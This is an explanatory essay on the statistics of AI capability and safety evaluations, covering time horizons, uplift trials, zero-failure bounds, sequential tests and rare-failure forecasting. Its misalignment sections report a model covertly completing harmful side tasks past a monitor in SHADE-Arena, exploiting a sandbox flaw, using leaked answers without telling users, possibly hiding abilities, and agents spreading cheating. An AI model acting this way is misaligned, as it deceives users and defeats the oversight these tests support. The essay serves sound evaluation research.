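To judge how well a model can do AI research, Anthropic relies more on staff experience than on test scores. It stopped running several older automated tests because recent models had beaten the highest human scores. In CoBench, an internal test, a model has to find the causes of real problems that Anthropic's engineers solved. The company thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85%. Mythos 5.1 scored below that, and slightly below Opus 5. The most important evidence was that staff had used Mythos 5.1 daily and did not find it close to replacing senior colleagues.

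Anthropic also combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98, with a published interval of 158.20 to 169.00. Opus 5 scored 160.73, which is within that range. Anthropic got the interval by recalculating the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. These subsets overlap heavily, so they vary less than new sets of benchmarks would. For a simple average, the spread between such subsets is half the standard error (√(0.2/0.8) = 0.5). The index isn't a simple average, but its interval is probably still much too narrow to reflect how much the score would vary across new sets of benchmarks.

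### Time horizons

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a measure called the time horizon to put results for tasks of very different lengths on one scale. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, using 170 tasks, mostly in software, that took people from a few seconds to many hours. They ran each model about eight times per task.

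To estimate the horizon, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

p(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p(t) is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%. METR gets its intervals by resampling families of related tasks, then tasks within each family, then runs of each task, and refitting the curve each time. This avoids counting repeated runs as new tasks.

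METR's time-horizon estimates have wide intervals. In November 2025 it estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In January 2026 it expanded the set to 228 tasks, including 31 that take people at least eight hours, up from 14. Its February estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, about 14.5 hours, still had an interval of 6 to 98 hours.

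The formula for the standard error of a fitted curve explains why. With one run per task, it is approximately

SE(log₂ h) = (1/β) × √((1 + d²/s²)/I)

I is the sum of p(1 − p) over all tasks, so tasks that the model always or never solves contribute almost nothing to it. For the tasks that do contribute, d is the distance from their average length to the horizon and s is the spread of their lengths, both measured in doublings of time.

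Suppose β is 0.4 and the tasks carry as much information as 60 tasks that the model has even odds of solving, so I is 15. If the horizon lies in the middle of the informative tasks, d is 0 and the interval extends a factor of 2.4 either way, or from about 4 to 24 hours for a horizon of 10 hours. If the informative tasks are mostly shorter than the horizon, with d = 3 and s = 2, the factor grows to 4.9 and the interval runs from about 2 to 49 hours. In practice, the information I also shrinks, because a stronger model solves more of the tasks every time.

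The real intervals also extend further above the estimate than below it. Many failures on ten-hour tasks would rule out a horizon of 100 hours, but a test with few such tasks can't produce many failures on them. METR's upper limit therefore reflects the shortage of long tasks as much as the model's ability.

The finding that horizons have grown quickly still holds, because they rose from seconds to hours within a few years, a much larger change than the width of any interval. Comparisons between two models are also more precise than their separate intervals suggest, because both models face the same tasks. But the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is too imprecise to show whether the model is above or below a safety threshold of, say, 40 hours.

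The time horizon also depends on the choice of a 50% success rate. In the logistic curve, a model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of length h × 2^(−1.39/β). METR estimated this length at 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, about a tenth of the 50% horizon. That is close to the figure in the *International AI Safety Report*, where Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) said AI agents could reliably complete half-hour tasks.

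METR also examined Mythos 5.1 before release. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and added three tests of its own. The model did very well at speeding up the training of a small language model, but remained below expert level at open-ended research and at judging conceptual arguments. METR tentatively concluded that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. Three tests alone would be weak evidence for this, but METR also used the information from Anthropic.

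### Trials with people

An uplift trial directly measures whether a model helps people do something dangerous. The other tests give only indirect evidence of this. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest uplift trial in a physical laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or only the internet (76 people). Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

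The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did 5 of the 76 without AI (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are consistent with AI having cut the success rate by about three quarters, more than doubled it, or had any effect in between.

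Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given the trial 90% power. Experts and experienced forecasters also overestimated success, predicting 12% and 27%. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds.

A rough calculation shows what a trial of this size can detect. At a two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of people needed per group is

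n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/(p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. If 5% succeed without AI and 19% with it, n = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.1539)/0.14², or about 81. With 76 people per group, success with AI must therefore reach a little over 19%. That means about 15 successes compared with 4, nearly a fourfold increase. (An exact test, which is stricter when successes are few, requires slightly more.) To detect a doubling from 5% to 10%, a trial would need about 430 people per group.

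Other outcomes in the same trial were more favourable to AI. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly all sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. However, that comparison excludes people who dropped out and is one of several that Hong and colleagues made.

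The AI group also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but the steps are not independent. The same people appear at every step, and anyone who reaches the sixth step of a task has already passed the fifth. A few unusually able people in one group could raise most of its 22 figures, so chance could produce a result that would be almost impossible if the steps were independent.

Hong and colleagues fitted a hierarchical model that combined all five tasks in the trial and allowed for differences in participants' skill. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. This suggests that the AI models of mid-2025 probably helped novices somewhat, but probably did not triple their success on a typical task. We can't infer today's worst case from the trial, because AI models have improved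 a great deal since then.

Developers' own trials are much smaller. According to Hong and colleagues, earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work were small (at most ten participants), short, or both. The trial for Claude Opus 4 described earlier had 8 to 10 people per group. With ten people per group and a pass-or-fail outcome, an increase from a 5% success rate would be detectable only if the rate rose above 50%.

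That trial used scores on a scale, which carry more information than passes and fails. If each group had nine people and their scores had a standard deviation of 13 points, the trial could detect a difference of about 18 points, so the actual difference of 38 points is convincing. But the interval for the ratio of 2.53 between the groups' average scores would run from about 1.7 to 3.8, which includes Anthropic's limit of 2.8. Such a trial can show that a model helps, but not whether it helps by more than a chosen factor, so Anthropic was right to treat the result as too close to call.

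Anthropic has continued to run such trials and reported two in biology for Claude Mythos Preview. For Mythos 5.1, it added an exercise in which five teams, each made up of a biologist with a doctorate and an expert in using language models, devised a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams had specialists in plant diseases and three had generalists. Graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the generalists had largely closed the expertise gap.

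With only five teams, no ranking could have shown a significant advantage for the specialists at the usual 5% level. Even if the two specialist teams had finished first and second, chance alone would produce that result one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose two teams out of five. The lack of a clear difference is therefore weak evidence that AI makes up for missing expertise.

A similarly small group of experts rated Mythos 5.1's help with chemistry. Two found it comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0 out of 4. With one dissenter out of three, the share of such experts who hold that view could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 79%. The experts' detailed comments may still be more informative than their ratings, because a single expert who finds a workable route to a weapon has shown that one exists.

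### Tests for deception, sabotage and cheating

In misalignment tests, an item is usually a scenario, a made-up situation that gives the model a chance to misbehave. The table shows the main counts for Mythos 5.1.

| Test | Behaviour | Scenarios or prompts | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated audit | many kinds, from deception to helping with misuse | about 2,100 | about 4,100 sessions |
| Automated audit with deployed safeguards | the same | about 720 | about 720 sessions |
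| SHADE-Arena | secretly completing a harmful side task | 24 | varies by task |
| MASK | contradicting its own beliefs under pressure | 904 | – |
| Transcript review | deliberately doing badly on capability tests | several tests | 800 transcripts |

In the automated audit, one AI model sets up each scenario and probes the model under test, and another grades the transcript on several dozen kinds of behaviour. Most scenarios get two sessions, so the effective sample size is between about 2,100 and 4,100. As with test questions, new scenarios usually add more information than repeated runs of old ones.

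In an extreme case, a model might always deceive the user in 5% of scenarios and never in the rest. A researcher who picks one scenario at random and runs it 1,000 times has a 95% chance of seeing no deception and reporting a rate near zero with a very narrow interval, and a 5% chance of reporting a rate near 100%. Running 1,000 different scenarios once each would give about 50 cases of deception and an interval of roughly 4% to 7%.

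Real scenarios are less extreme, but the argument holds whenever rates differ between them. If the average rate is 5% and scenarios vary around it with a standard deviation of 10 points, the estimate from one scenario has a standard error of at least 10 points, however often the researcher repeats it. With 1,000 scenarios run once each, the standard error is 0.7 points. Running a single scenario many times makes sense when the question is about that scenario, for example whether a developer's fix worked for a known incident.

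Even the audit's 2,100 scenarios may include few that test a specific behaviour. The grader scores every transcript for every behaviour, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for helping with biological weapons. If only 1% of scenarios gave the model a real chance to help with such weapons, the effective sample for that behaviour would be about 20 scenarios. A rise of five points out of ten in each of those would move the overall average by just 0.05. Anthropic says the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, which is fair, since every model faces the same scenarios.

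Rare behaviours are even harder to measure. In one of thousands of trials run by an outside partner, the model exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. If a scenario triggers a behaviour once in 1,000 runs, two sessions will almost always miss it. Anthropic accepts that some behaviours are too rare to measure well with any feasible number of sessions.

SHADE-Arena has 24 tasks, in which the developer instructs the model to do a legitimate job and a harmful one without alerting a monitor. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 16% to 17% of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning, and in about 25% when it couldn't. Anthropic calculated its intervals by resampling attempts within the 24 tasks, so they don't account for uncertainty from the choice of tasks. If the model always succeeded at four of the tasks and always failed at the other twenty, the interval for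 its success rate on similar tasks would be 7% to 36%.

Anthropic had an AI grader review 500 random transcripts from its biology tests and 300 from its cybersecurity tests for signs that the model was hiding its abilities, and the grader found none. Transcripts from the same test resemble one another, so the review covers far fewer than 800 distinct situations. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic acknowledges small samples. Mythos 5.1 used leaked answers to coding tasks without telling the user 70.1% of the time, and Anthropic notes that the differences from three of its other models were not statistically significant.

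Experiments on groups of agents can reach much larger totals. A hypothetical study of whether AI agents pick up cheating from one another might use 20,000 agents, in 80 networks of 250, with copies of six models and five kinds of task. In this example, few agents cheat on their own, but 90% cheat after seeing a teammate get away with it.

These would not be 20,000 independent subjects, because two copies of one model with the same instructions differ only by chance, like two runs of one item. The claim that AI models in general pick up cheating from one another would rest on a sample of six models, or effectively fewer if their developers had trained them in similar ways. The claim that this happens across different kinds of work would rest on a sample of five tasks.

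Agents within a network would also influence each other, which is what such an experiment studies. One agent's early cheating could spread to dozens of others. By the design effect from the previous section, if the correlation between agents in the same network were 0.1, 250 agents would carry as much information as about 10 independent ones, and all 20,000 as much as about 770. The number of separate networks therefore matters more than their size, just as the number of villages matters more than their population in a vaccine trial that treats whole villages.

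An effect this large would probably survive the correction, since a jump from rare cheating to 90% would be convincing even with a few dozen independent observations. Registering the analysis in advance would guard against picking the most striking of many results, but it would not make the agents independent. The exact percentage would be less reliable, because a seventh model or a different task could shift it by far more than a confidence interval based on 20,000 agents would suggest.

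## What can a test with no observed failures rule out?

A test with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but it can't show that a model never fails. With n independent trials, that limit is about 3/n at 95% confidence. A developer who tries 520 harmful prompts and gets no harmful answer can rule out a rate above about 0.6% for prompts of that kind, but not a rate of 0.1%.

### The exact bound and the rule of three

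If a model fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A 99% bound uses 0.01 instead of 0.05. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is close to −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. This gives the shortcut p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, medical writers first discussed the rule in 1975, and drug regulators now expect companies to use it for side effects that never occurred in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30. For smaller samples, the shortcut sets the bound a little too high. With no failures in ten trials, it gives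 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, by Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs, applies the exact bound to public safety tests. Zero failures on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or one in 174. Zero failures in 2,100, the size of the largest of the paper's eight tests, gives 0.14%, or one in 701. These bounds are one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval for AdvBench would extend to 0.71%, because half of the 5% covers errors in the other direction.

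| Failure rate | Clean trials needed to exclude it | Chance of a clean result in 520 trials | Chance of a clean result in 2,100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59.4% | 12.2% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 94.9% | 81.1% |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 99.5% | 97.9% |

A model that fails on 0.1% of harmful requests would show no failures on AdvBench more often than not. A model that fails on 0.01% would almost always show none, yet it would give about 100 harmful answers per million such requests.

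The bound also assumes that the evaluator notices every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a "zero events" report to ask how thorough the detection was. In the review of 800 transcripts described earlier, Anthropic's AI grader found no sign that Claude Mythos 5.1 was hiding its abilities. If the transcripts were independent and the grader misses nothing, the bound is 0.37%. If the grader catches only half of such cases, the bound rises to 0.75%.

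### What counts as one trial

In 2023 Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 prompts and sampled five responses to each. The model card reports four cases in which the answer was more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur reads this as 4 of 328 prompts, with an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. The interval is useful for judging prompts, but users receive responses, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. If Anthropic counted a prompt when at least one of its five responses was harmful, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%.

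Even if every response had been harmless, the bound would have depended on whether the unit was the response or the prompt. Zero of 1,640 responses gives a bound of 0.18%, and zero of 328 prompts gives 0.91%. For a claim about new prompts, the effective sample size is between 328 and 1,640, depending on the design effect from the section on comparing models. Responses to the same prompt probably resemble one another, because in one of the four cases Claude 2 went wrong in about half of its sampled responses.

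Running each test item only once can miss fairly common failures. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) describes tests of whether AI agents do irreversible damage while carrying out a task. The most capable model in the study did damage in 5 of 32 runs of one task and completed it properly in the other 27, so an audit with one run would miss the damage 84% of the time. At that rate, an auditor needs 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the damage. If the true rate is 5.3%, the lower end of the exact 95% confidence interval, the auditor needs about 55 runs.

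Chatbots show the same pattern at much lower rates. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. With one answer per request at temperature 0, 0.3% to 16.6% of requests produced a harmful answer, depending on the model. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 17.9% to 99.5% produced at least one.

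Some of that increase may come from grading errors. Angell and colleagues used an AI judge, and a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless. The actual error rate seems to be lower, since only 17.9% of requests led to a flagged answer from the safest model. But a test for very rare failures needs a judge that raises false alarms even less often than those failures occur.

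### How far a clean result should shift the odds

A developer may want to know whether safety training has halved a model's failure rate. Kaur measures the evidence with a likelihood ratio, the probability of the observed result at the higher failure rate divided by its probability at the lower one. If the higher rate is p and the lower one is rp, a clean test of n prompts has the ratio

Λ₀ = ((1 − p)/(1 − rp))^n

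If a test of 520 prompts produces no failures, the likelihood ratio of a 0.1% failure rate to a 0.05% rate is 0.77. For someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test, the probability of the higher rate should fall only slightly, from 50% to 44%. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.073, and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%.

The number of clean prompts needed to multiply the odds by a chosen factor τ is approximately

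n = −ln τ/(p(1 − r))

Halving the odds takes 138 prompts when p is 1% and 13,862 when it is 0.01%. Kaur assumes that a benchmark of more than 100,000 independent trials is not feasible. Under that limit, a test with no failures can halve the odds only if p is above about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. A tenfold reduction requires p above about one in 22,000. For rarer failures, Kaur concludes that developers should seek other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks. How large a reduction to require depends on how harmful each of the two kinds of error is, which is covered in the section on auditors.

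A large clean test can still be useful below the boundary. Zero failures in 100,000 trials limits the rate to 0.003%, which may be low enough for many purposes. The boundary applies to the harder task of distinguishing a very low rate from a rate half as high. Even comparing the very low rate with a rate of exactly zero would lower the boundary for halving the odds only to about one in 144,000.

Kaur also compares a clean test with one that has a single failure. For one failure, the ratio is

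Λ₁ = (1/r) × ((1 − p)/(1 − rp))^(n − 1)

In a test of 520 prompts, observing exactly one failure raises the odds that the failure rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by 54%, while observing none lowers them by 23%, so the single failure is stronger evidence. If the higher rate is p and the lower rate is rp, a result with no failures becomes stronger evidence as p rises. The two results are equally strong when p is about ln(1/r)/(2n(1 − r)), where n is the number of prompts, which gives 0.133% for 520 prompts and r = 0.5. When both rates are much lower, one failure still nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate, but a result with no failures leaves them almost unchanged.

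Kaur calculates that, at a rate p of 1%, a test with no failures carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a test with a single failure. Both results favour the safer model at that rate, because a developer would expect about five failures in 520 prompts at 1% and two or three at 0.5%. A single failure favours the less safe model only when p is below about 0.27%. The calculation concerns how often a model fails. If the question is whether it can produce a harmful output at all, one reproduced example is nearly conclusive, and no number of trials without a failure could prove that it cannot.

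Comparing two models takes far more prompts than bounding the failure rate of one. Kaur calculates that detecting a drop in failure rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes about 3,679 prompts per model with a one-sided test at the 5% level, or 4,670 with a two-sided test. None of the eight public tests is large enough for this comparison, but seven have the 299 prompts needed to rule out a 1% failure rate if no failures occur.

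Even a model with a true failure rate of 0.5% would get through 299 prompts without a failure only 22% of the time. To have an 80% chance of showing that such a model's rate is below 1%, a developer needs about 1,940 prompts and must allow up to 12 failures. The one-sided comparison needs nearly four times as many, 7,358 prompts across both models, because both scores contain noise.

All these figures assume approximately independent trials and a fixed scoring rule. A stricter rule that also flags borderline answers raises the measured failure rate, which can allow a benchmark to detect a category of harm it would otherwise miss. Kaur assumed the failure rates, using published estimates where they existed, and does not claim that any particular category of help with weapons falls below the boundary. The test prompts must also represent those the model will face in use. Finding no failures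 on one set of prompts places no limit on failures on another set without an assumption that links the two.

### Absence as a hypothesis, and when to stop

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) formalises the approach of a developer who presumes a model is dangerous. The starting hypothesis is that the model succeeds at the dangerous task at a rate of at least p₀, the safety threshold. The evaluator can declare the capability absent only if the model succeeds so rarely in testing that a model with a true success rate of p₀ would be unlikely to succeed as rarely.

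If a policy treats a 5% success rate as dangerous, the evaluator needs at least 59 trials, all unsuccessful, to rule out that rate with the usual 95% confidence. Zero successes in 33 trials rules out only rates above 8.7%, so a test of that length cannot support a claim that the rate is below 5%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their method to published data and found that several widely cited reports that a capability was absent had too little power for the thresholds implied by their policy claims.

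They also propose using the sequential probability ratio test, which keeps a running total of the evidence. The evaluator checks this total after every trial and stops once the evidence is strong enough. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed-length test with the same guarantees.

Suppose the evaluator wants to distinguish a dangerous rate of 1% from an acceptable one of 0.5%. Each unsuccessful attempt by the model adds ln(0.995/0.99), or about 0.005, to the total. Each success subtracts ln 2, or 0.69, which cancels about 138 unsuccessful attempts. The evaluator accepts a 5% risk of clearing a dangerous model and a 20% risk of not clearing an acceptable one. The test ends with a safe verdict if the total reaches ln(0.80/0.05) = 2.77, and without a safe verdict if it falls to ln(0.20/0.95) = −1.56.

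A model that never succeeds gets a safe verdict after 551 trials. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% takes roughly 1,230 trials on average, over a third fewer than the 1,940 in the fixed test, and a model with a rate of 1% takes about 690. These last two figures are averages, so a single evaluation could need more trials than the fixed test.

An evaluator who wants to stop early needs a method designed for early stopping. *CELEUS* (2026) warns that an ordinary confidence interval can become invalid if an evaluator keeps updating it and uses it to decide when to stop. Restarting a test and reporting only the best run is even worse. A model with a 1% failure rate has a 5% chance of passing 299 prompts without a failure, but a developer who makes ten separate attempts has a 40% chance of getting at least one such run.

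*CELEUS* uses e-processes to solve the stopping problem. An e-process is a running score that starts at 1. If the starting hypothesis is true, the expected score is at most 1 whenever the evaluator stops, so the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The likelihood ratio in favour of the lower rate is one such score. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, it reaches 20 after 595 clean trials, about twice the 299 that the fixed test needs. But it can still reach 20 after a few failures if enough clean trials follow.

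*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends this approach to auditors who choose each test case based on earlier results. It tests the hypothesis that the model has no failure modes against the hypothesis that the auditor will find one. The result is a fail if the audit rejects the first hypothesis, a pass if it rejects the second, and inconclusive if it rejects neither.

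### Better elicitation and positive controls

An evaluator can also get more evidence from each trial. Let q₁ be the chance that an attack succeeds against a dangerous model and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. Kaur shows that m independent attacks without success multiply the odds of danger by ((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))^m. If an expert red team would break a dangerous model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time, a single failed campaign divides the odds of danger by nine. On a benchmark where each prompt succeeds 0.1% of the time against a dangerous model and 0.05% of the time against an acceptable one, the same reduction would take about 4,400 prompts with no successes.

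A high success rate is not enough by itself. If the team would also break an acceptable model 85% of the time, a failed campaign cuts the odds by only a third, and five such failures provide less evidence than one by the more discriminating team. Kaur chose these rates for illustration. Each campaign counts as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred prompts, each building on the last reply. A second trial requires a fresh start with a different operator or seed.

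To estimate q₁, an evaluator needs a positive control, which is a reference model known to have the capability. Developers often build such models, but according to Kaur they almost never report how often their tests detect the capability in these models. Without that detection rate, a reader can't tell whether a test found no failures because the model is safe or because the test is too weak to detect them.

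The control campaigns are also a sample, so they only give an estimate of q₁. If the red team breaks the reference model in 9 of 10 campaigns, the 95% Wilson interval for q₁ runs from 60% to 98%. If q₁ is 60% and q₀ is still 10%, a failed campaign against the new model cuts the odds by a factor of 2.25 instead of 9. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model that the evaluator already knows to be acceptable.

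The method also assumes that the new model would respond to the attack as the reference model did. A model that recognises a test and hides its ability breaks this assumption, which makes the evidence weaker than the formula implies. The UK AISI says an argument from inability needs evidence that the evaluators drew out the model's full ability and that the model was not deliberately underperforming. It considers the argument good for systems with low enough capabilities but less convincing as test results approach the danger threshold.

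### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Importance sampling makes rare failures common and then corrects for having done so. Angell and colleagues build an unsafe version of a model by adding a vector to its activations that makes refusals less likely. They sample answers from this version, and a judge marks each one as harmful (h = 1) or harmless (h = 0). The estimated probability that the original model gives a harmful answer to the prompt is the average of

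h × (probability of the answer under the original model)/(probability under the unsafe version)

If a failing answer is 1,000 times as likely under the unsafe version, it counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, the method can estimate failure probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no failures at that rate. It matched estimates from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

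The evaluator needs access to the model's weights, and the unsafe version must produce the same kinds of harmful answer as the original. If the original sometimes fails in a way that the unsafe version almost never does, the estimate will usually be too low. An accurate estimate for one prompt is also of little use for predicting the results of others. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹², but one of 25 harmless-looking rewrites of the request raised it to 0.15%.

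Rare prompts therefore need a separate method. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a test to the riskiest that a model will meet in use. They estimate the probability p that each prompt draws out the unwanted behaviour and convert it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maximums, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above a high score ψ is close to a straight line, aψ + b. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores. According to the fitted line, one prompt in n scores above −(ln n + b)/a.

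In an invented example, the probability p of a harmful answer is one in a million for the riskiest prompt in 100 and one in 10,000 for the riskiest in 1,000. Between the two, −ln p shrinks by a factor of 1.5, from 13.8 to 9.2, and the straight line implies that it will shrink by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. A developer who has observed no harmful answers could therefore forecast a probability of 0.2% for the riskiest prompt in 10,000, 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000 and 6.5% for the riskiest in a million.

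Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes little compute but misses other responses that would give the same help.

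The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, but attackers adapt their prompts. The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, while a popular model may receive billions. Each line is fitted to only ten points, so the forecast is sensitive to which prompts happen to be in the test, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge.

Angell and colleagues combined extreme value theory with their own probability estimates, and their forecasts for unseen prompts were accurate. But their test was easier because they split 7,725 rewrites of 309 requests at random, using 30% to make the forecast and 70% to check it. Rewrites of the same request would almost always have appeared in both sets. The set used to check the forecast was also only about 2.3 times as large as the set used to make it.

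Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) ran a harder test in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They used real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic and measured the probability that a model begins its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the result for another 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

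Schwarzer and Niekum trace the error to several causes. Random noise in the highest scores usually makes the forecast too high, which is the safer direction. If the tail curves, the forecast can be wrong in either direction. The most dangerous case is when a rare type of prompt is missing from the test, because the forecast is then based only on ordinary prompts. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts, so a test of 44 prompts would miss them about 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 would include at least one about 94% of the time.

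Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its risk scores follow the line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. They warn that the model might learn to lower its scores without becoming safer, for instance by revealing the password later in its reply, so they recommend checking the model with measurements not used in training. The training also needs examples of the rare prompts. If a model's behaviour on common prompts carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecast from common prompts alone can work.

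## How many text examples stand behind a feature label?

A feature label is usually based on a few dozen text excerpts, and researchers check it on 8 to 100 more. That is enough to estimate the average accuracy of labels precisely across hundreds of features, but not the accuracy of a single label. Researchers also learn little from the usual tests about how often a feature fails to fire on text that fits its label.

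### Writing and scoring a label

A sparse autoencoder can have more than 100,000 features, too many for people to label by hand, so researchers use language models instead. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, ran several small models over 10 million tokens (words or word fragments) and recorded where each feature was active. They sampled about 500 features per dictionary. For each one, they asked a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, to write a description based on 40 excerpts in which the feature was active, with the active tokens highlighted. They then gave Llama the description and asked it to predict the feature's activity in 50 excerpts where it was active and 50 where it was not.

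Researchers score such predictions in three main ways. In detection, the scoring model reads an excerpt and answers whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, the excerpt has marks on some of its tokens, and the model answers whether the marked tokens fit the label. The score for detection or fuzzing is the share of right answers or the AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance. In simulation, the model predicts how strongly the feature fires on every token, and the score is the correlation between the true activations a and the predictions â:

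r = Cov(a, â)/(SD(a) × SD(â))

A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Simulation takes much more computing, so Paulo and colleagues used it on only 50 features per dictionary.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) gives the labelling model up to 30 text excerpts: the ten with the strongest activation and five from each quarter of the feature's activation range. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders, scores each label on 14 excerpts. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses eight. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined the test results for 500 random features of GPT-2 small, an early language model, that are stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their labels.

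The table's last column gives an approximate 95% margin of error for one feature with a score near 80%, assuming independent excerpts. A dash means no figure is given.

| Pipeline | Excerpts to write a label | Excerpts to score it | Features scored per dictionary | Features in dictionary | Margin for one feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | 40 | 50 active, 50 inactive | 500 | 32,768 to 131,072 | ±8 points |
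| Delisle and Tan | up to 30 | up to 50 active, 50 inactive | 100 most important, 100 random | 3,072 to 16,384 | ±9 points |
| Karvonen and colleagues | – | 4 active, 10 random | 1,000 | about 4,000 to 1 million | ±21 points |
| Neuronpedia, in Chen | – | 20 active, 5 inactive | 500 | – | ±20 points |
| *Beyond Token Scale* | – | 4 active, 4 inactive | 1,000 | – | ±28 points |

Even 40 excerpts are a small sample of a feature's activity. In one of the dictionaries that Paulo and colleagues trained, 32 of 32,768 features are active on each token, so the average feature fires about 9,800 times in 10 million tokens. If 40 randomly chosen excerpts all fit one description, up to 7% of the firings could still have another meaning, according to the exact bound from the previous section. With 15 excerpts, the limit rises to 18%.

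The bound does not apply if researchers choose only the excerpts with the strongest activation, because weaker activations may have a different meaning. Paulo and colleagues drew four excerpts from each of ten activation levels and still found that labels were less accurate for weak activations than for strong ones. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o reads only a feature's top-activating excerpts, and labels and rates the feature in the same step. This rating measures how coherent those excerpts look, not the label's predictive accuracy.

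### The error in a label score

If a scoring model classifies 80 of 100 excerpts correctly, the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy is 71% to 87%. Its accuracy may also differ between active and inactive excerpts. For example, it could classify all 50 inactive excerpts correctly but only 30 of the 50 active ones, and the interval for active excerpts would then be 46% to 72%.

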